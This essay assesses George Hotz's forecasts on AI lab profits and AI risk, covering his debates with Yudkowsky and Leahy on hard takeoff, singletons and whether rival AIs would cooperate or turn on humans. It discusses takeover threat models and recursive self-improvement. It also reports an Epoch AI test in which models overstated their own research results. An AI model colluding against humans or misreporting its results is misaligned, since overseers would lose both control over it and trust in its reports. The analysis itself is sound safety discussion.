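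The labs' revenue also shows that customers will pay for their models. In February 2026, a year after Hotz's original argument, Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025. OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month that March. But Hotz's forecast was about profit, and both companies lost money in 2025. *Portents Of Doom* (dshr, 2026), a blog post deeply skeptical of the industry, argues that the labs had been inflating demand with subsidies they could no longer afford. If so, some of that revenue came from selling below cost.

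Their valuations depend on investors expecting large future profits. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. A mature company might sell for 20 times its annual profit. At that ratio, Anthropic would need to make a profit of $19 billion a year and OpenAI about $43 billion. Each figure was higher than the company's annual revenue at the time.

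In a June 2026 post called *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*, Hotz attributes such prices to fear. One reader in the Hacker News thread explained that if AI is going to take everyone's job, anyone who doesn't want to be poor forever has to invest in it. Another asked for evidence and noted that, by Hotz's own account, institutional investors mostly don't believe in mass unemployment and invest accordingly, which is a serious problem for the theory. Fast-growing revenue explains high prices without any doom, even if the prices are too high. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) give a less conspiratorial explanation, that founders who really did fear corporate AI gave in to the same market incentives as everyone else.

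Hotz's forecast about who will profit from AI is unresolved. A few years of healthy profits at the labs while good free models are available would refute it. Even if he is right, customers may not be the only ones to benefit. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, also expects models to become commodities but thinks the value will go to the companies that build applications on them. Hotz has been less consistent about this than he sounds. In June he wrote that "nobody is getting a monopoly on AI", but by November 17 he was warning in *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026) that Anthropic's vision of a single dominant AI "may win".

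He also has money at stake. Tiny corp sells computers for running models at home or in the office, so it does better if the free models are good and people distrust the closed ones. This is a reason to discount his predictions about the labs' profits, but it makes his praise for Astra, Gemini and Fable more believable, because that praise helps his competitors.

In his newest forecast, on November 30, Hotz wrote that "if everything goes OK" he will have "something local that's clearly smarter than me in a year or two". By "local" he means a model running on machines he owns, and the deadline is the end of November 2028. The forecast is *unresolved*, and "smarter" is vague, but he has already supplied a way to check the programming part. An open-weight model running on his own hardware would have to pass the hidden tests that Kimi failed and write better GPU kernels than he does.

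## How did his view of AI risk change?

The trials that changed Hotz's mind about coding agents also made him "take AI safety more seriously," he wrote in the same post of November 30, 2026. He was now "even more scared" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. He also feared a singleton, a single AI or group powerful enough to decide the future alone.

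Since he was a teenager, Hotz has expected machines to surpass people. For years he denied only that this would happen suddenly and that one actor would end up in charge.

### A believer at 15, a critic at 33

Around 2004, when he was 15, Hotz came across a text on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website about the singularity, when machines overtake human intelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. Hotz became depressed that "machines were going to be better than me at everything", skipped school and failed classes. He still seems to have believed in a fast takeoff in his mid-twenties, when his USENIX speaker biography said humanity had about 19 years left. He says he stopped believing in it after building things in the real world.

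By the summer of 2023 he was arguing against Yudkowsky in public. In a June interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*), Fridman asked whether he agreed that AI would almost surely kill everyone. "Yes, but maybe for a different reason," Hotz said. Three minutes later he took most of it back, saying that AI would kill "everything we call society today" but that killing the whole species would be incredibly hard.

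Hotz worried instead about what other people would do with AI. He argued that countries haven't used nuclear weapons to kill everyone because nobody gains anything from irradiated rubble, but that somebody will use AI because it can serve much more precise aims, such as manipulating a population. He imagined a video feed so compelling that viewers forget to eat or stop having children, and a few survivors who live rather like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology.

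On August 10 he published the blog post *There is no hard takeoff*, and five days later he debated Yudkowsky. The same summer he debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. He conceded a lot to both, accepting that AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system could have any goal. He told Leahy that machine intelligence was bound to pass human intelligence, because people had hardly changed since 1980 and computers had changed enormously.

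### Does the physical world set the pace?

In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written the day after the debate, geohot (2023) predicted that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable". He estimated the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a million petaflops) and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops, or 20 petaflops per person. The machines' computing power would have to double about 16 times to close that 80,000-fold gap. Factories were adding 0.5 zettaflops a year, a quarter of the existing stock, so he assumed one doubling every four years. On those figures, machines would match humanity's computing power in about 2087.

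That date depends heavily on the growth rate. Even 25% a year, compounded, doubles the stock in about three years, which brings the date forward to the 2070s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, 16 doublings take 13 years and end in about 2037. Hotz was counting every machine in the world, but much of AI runs on Nvidia's chips, and by this estimate their computing power was growing much faster than his four-year doubling.

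He also argued that the brain is close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. If so, machines could never be much more efficient than people. Yudkowsky thought the brain was about a million times above the limit, and the gap also appears large on Hotz's own numbers. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase almost 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Hotz estimates that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so each would have to erase more than 300,000 bits for the brain to be at the limit. Limited efficiency wouldn't do much to restrict machines' total computing power anyway, because a data center can draw a billion watts, as much as 50 million brains.

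His argument from manufacturing is better. He told Fridman that a machine would need a chip factory to reproduce, and that a chip factory depends on most of modern society. He expected superintelligence to arrive long before robots that could survive alone, so an AI that destroyed civilization probably wouldn't survive either.

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, his July 2026 attack on a scenario called AI 2040, Hotz wrote, "You cannot take over the world with tokens," meaning the pieces of text that language models produce. He added examples of delays of the kind he knew from making comma.ai's devices: suppliers ship the wrong part, the cheap boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make. A smarter engineer wouldn't speed up chipmaking much, he argued, because people do very little of the work.

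Yudkowsky answered in 2023 that AI doesn't have to improve quickly to be dangerous. It only has to get far enough ahead of people, as chess programs did. He said no group of people could beat Stockfish 15, however long they practiced together. Hotz kept returning to the timing, because slow improvement would leave time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI want what people want. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen the people working on alignment and didn't expect them to solve it.

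Leahy questioned whether progress had to wait for new hardware. He said someone might discover an algorithm that could run a human-level mind on a cell phone, and that more than a hundred actors already had enough computing power to "break the world" with the right software. This is a serious problem for the supply-chain argument, because software that gets ten times as much out of every chip has the same effect as ten times as many chips, without the three-month wait.

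Hotz granted this on November 30. He wrote that a lot of software is badly optimized, so there is "a bit of a powder keg" in what today's hardware could do with much better programs. He also noted that a brain needs far less data than a model, which suggests that AI training can become far more efficient.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Better software leads to a hard takeoff only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose AI takes a year to double in ability, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Then the total time for any number of doublings stays under 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years, and toward the end they come days and then hours apart. If every doubling takes a year instead, progress is fast but people can follow it. Hotz was describing this steadier kind of growth in 2023 when he wrote that an economy doubling every two years "sounds awesome".

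There is now good evidence that the feedback exists. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But we can't infer from one doubling of the pace whether it will double again. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't work out much more.

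In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users. The slowest steps limit the whole project, so Hotz's point about the boat from China applies to software as well. If AI did three quarters of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would be only four times faster.

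Epoch AI tested whether models can invent better training methods, the step that a takeoff needs most. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to develop a method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one themselves.

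AI is speeding up AI research, but through 2026 people were still supplying important ideas and doing the parts that agents do badly, so this was not a hard takeoff. Hotz's forecast that there won't be one is *unresolved* because it has no end date.

His "slow and predictable" forecast has done worse. "Predictable" *failed* by his own account, since he expected progress to level off in the spring of 2026 and had to retract that by November. He was closer to the truth in June 2023, when he told Fridman that predicting text would never be enough for general intelligence, which would probably take reinforcement learning "in fancy environments". "Slow" is *unresolved*, even if a model programs better than Hotz, because his measure compares all the world's machines with all of humanity.

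### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Hotz argued that no single AI could dominate because there would be many of them, pursuing different goals and as divided as people are. He saw no reason for them to unite against humans when humans fight each other all the time.

Yudkowsky compared adding more rival AIs to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine. An inventor can add gears until he loses track of the flaw, but the machine still won't run because no gear supplies energy. Similarly, he argued, more rival AIs won't save people if none of them wants people to survive.

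The debate then narrowed to whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate. Hotz was 99% sure this was impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time.

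MIRI's researchers had found a way for simple programs to cooperate if they can read each other's source code. Each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. geohot objected that this doesn't work for programs in general, and he expected real AIs to remain enormous tables of numbers that nobody can prove much about. He also said his source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with. These are good objections, and even an AI that did hand over its code would have to convince the other that it was really running that code.

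But Hotz was defending the case that suited him best, a game played only once. Cooperation gets much easier if the same two players will probably meet again. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If the chance of another round after each one is *p*, steady cooperation is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *p*) points, and defecting now is worth 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Cooperation scores at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. Neither player has to read the other's source code. People keep up contracts and alliances in much the same way, without being able to read each other's minds.

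The AIs' bargain could also exclude people. Hotz told Leahy that people mostly team up to take advantage of someone else. If AIs do the same, they would have a reason to team up against humans.

AIs could also fail together without making any bargain. If millions of people run copies of the same few open-weight models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in every copy of that model. And a permanent war among AIs could be dangerous for humans. Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated the Yudkowsky debate, asked why AIs wouldn't come for people once they had used up the rest of the solar system. Hotz said this would take so long that it was a problem for future generations, which doesn't solve it.

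His forecast that nobody will win outright is *unresolved*. It looks reasonable for now because three companies made the models that impressed him in November.

### Who should control AI?

Hotz told Leahy that he feared a world in which a small group had a superintelligence and he didn't, rather than superintelligence itself. He compared the owner of a superintelligence to the owner of a chicken farm, "chicken man", who rules the chickens because he is smarter than they are. Hotz said that if only trusted people may have powerful AI, then he is the chicken. He told Fridman that he started tiny corp for the same reason, "to make sure power stays decentralized".

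His remedy in July 2026 was AI that runs on its owner's machine and obeys only its owner. "It never refuses a request, and it is always working on your behalf," he wrote. In one of his milder examples, he wants an assistant that finds him the best price on a hotel, not one whose maker has a deal with a booking site.

The obvious danger is misuse, because an AI that obeys every owner also obeys those who want to hurt people. Suppose a hundred groups have AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a year. With one group in charge it is 0.1%, but nobody can stop that group if it turns tyrannical. Leahy took the danger of tyranny seriously too. He thought a superintelligence controlled by a sadist would be worse than one that simply killed everyone.

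The risk from AI depends largely on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Hotz said in 2023 that encryption favors the defender, nuclear weapons favor the attacker, and it was unclear which side AI would favor. In November 2026 he thought attackers might get well ahead online for a while. If they do, it would be a bad time to give everyone an AI that never refuses.

Leahy's deeper objection was that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence obey anyone. Unless someone solved that problem, he expected superintelligent AIs to deal with each other and ignore people, including their builders. Hotz thought the problem had no technical solution. "I'm going to be nice to it, treat it as an equal," he said, and beyond that he could only hope for the best. He added that people who tried to keep an AI in a box would make it hate them. His 2026 plan, in which an AI runs in his basement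 and does whatever he asks, is hard to reconcile with those remarks.

They also disagreed about slowing down. Leahy wanted at least a few years to understand the technology better. Hotz said worldwide coordination on that would require "some unbelievable degree of tyranny", and added, "I'd rather die". On November 30, 2026 he wrote, "If we could somehow magically pause AI, I'd be onboard". He would now welcome a pause in principle, but he still wouldn't support one in practice because he fears it would centralize power. He would rather take his chances with nature than with "Psychopaths, who are tyrannical and cruel".

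### Why the fear grew

Hotz gave two different explanations in 2026 for why he had doubted AI doom. In July he said that a sudden takeover was physically impossible because intelligence can't turn lead into gold or make a boat go faster. In *My Empire of Dirt*, on November 17, he wrote that he had trusted people and had thought nobody capable "would be stupid enough to summon the demon" and expect it to serve them.

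If the July argument were enough, it wouldn't matter who tried. In November, Hotz still thought physical limits would make takeoff too slow to prevent a war, but he no longer thought this slowness made anyone safe.

The November explanation also doesn't fit what he said in 2023, when he did not trust people to hold back. He told Fridman that humanity would press the "little red button" of AI because of its nature, and he told Leahy that everybody was trying to scam everybody. It seems more likely that he always feared a small group with superintelligence and that the models of 2026 made such a group easier to imagine.

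The group he means is Anthropic. Hotz calls the singleton its ideology and accuses the company of cutting everyone else out. In the future he describes, AI agents do business only with other agents, and nobody needs chip suppliers or customers. He blames effective altruism, which he calls a cult. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has had many followers in AI safety. He also says such an economy wouldn't need Anthropic's own researchers or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which is very close to what Leahy had told him three years earlier.

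Anthropic's stated position is nearly the opposite. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 lists a takeover by a small group, including Anthropic's own employees, among the worst possible outcomes and instructs Claude not to help with one. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, but the same article, *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026).

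Hotz offers no evidence that Anthropic plans to dominate anyone. His claim about what it is building has better support, since METR found that Anthropic's AI is already speeding up the company's research. A company can create the means for a singleton even if it sincerely opposes one.

Hotz still doesn't share Yudkowsky's view that AI will probably kill everyone. "I don't think this ends humanity," he wrote on November 17. On November 30, he wrote that it was unlikely but "not 0" that someone might gain such an advantage that they think they can wipe everyone else out.

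### Forecasts still open

- **World war.** On November 17 Hotz predicted that recursive self-improvement and an attempt at domination would lead to World War III. He gave no date, so this is *unresolved* and can't be proved wrong. He added that China and its allies would win if the war lasted more than a year, which nobody can score unless the war happens.
- **A cyber disruption in 2027.** He thinks daily life might be disrupted on the scale of COVID if attackers gain a big advantage for a while. This is *unresolved* until the end of 2027, but since he called it only possible, a quiet year wouldn't refute it. He isn't very worried, because people don't need the internet "to eat and breathe". That is too relaxed, given how much hospitals, payments and food deliveries now depend on it.
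- **No superintelligence before August 2033.** He told Yudkowsky in 2023 that it wouldn't arrive within ten years. Asked how he knew, he said that in 2015 he had predicted no self-driving cars within ten years. It was a poor example, given Waymo's driverless service. The forecast is *unresolved*, and his own expectation of a local model "clearly smarter than me" by 2028 makes it look less safe.
- **The end in about 2034.** The 19-year forecast is *unresolved* as well, though Hotz himself no longer seems to believe it.
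- **Successors.** In July 2026 he wrote that machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, are probably humanity's long-term successors, partly because they are better suited to space. With no date and no definition of a successor, this is *untestable*.
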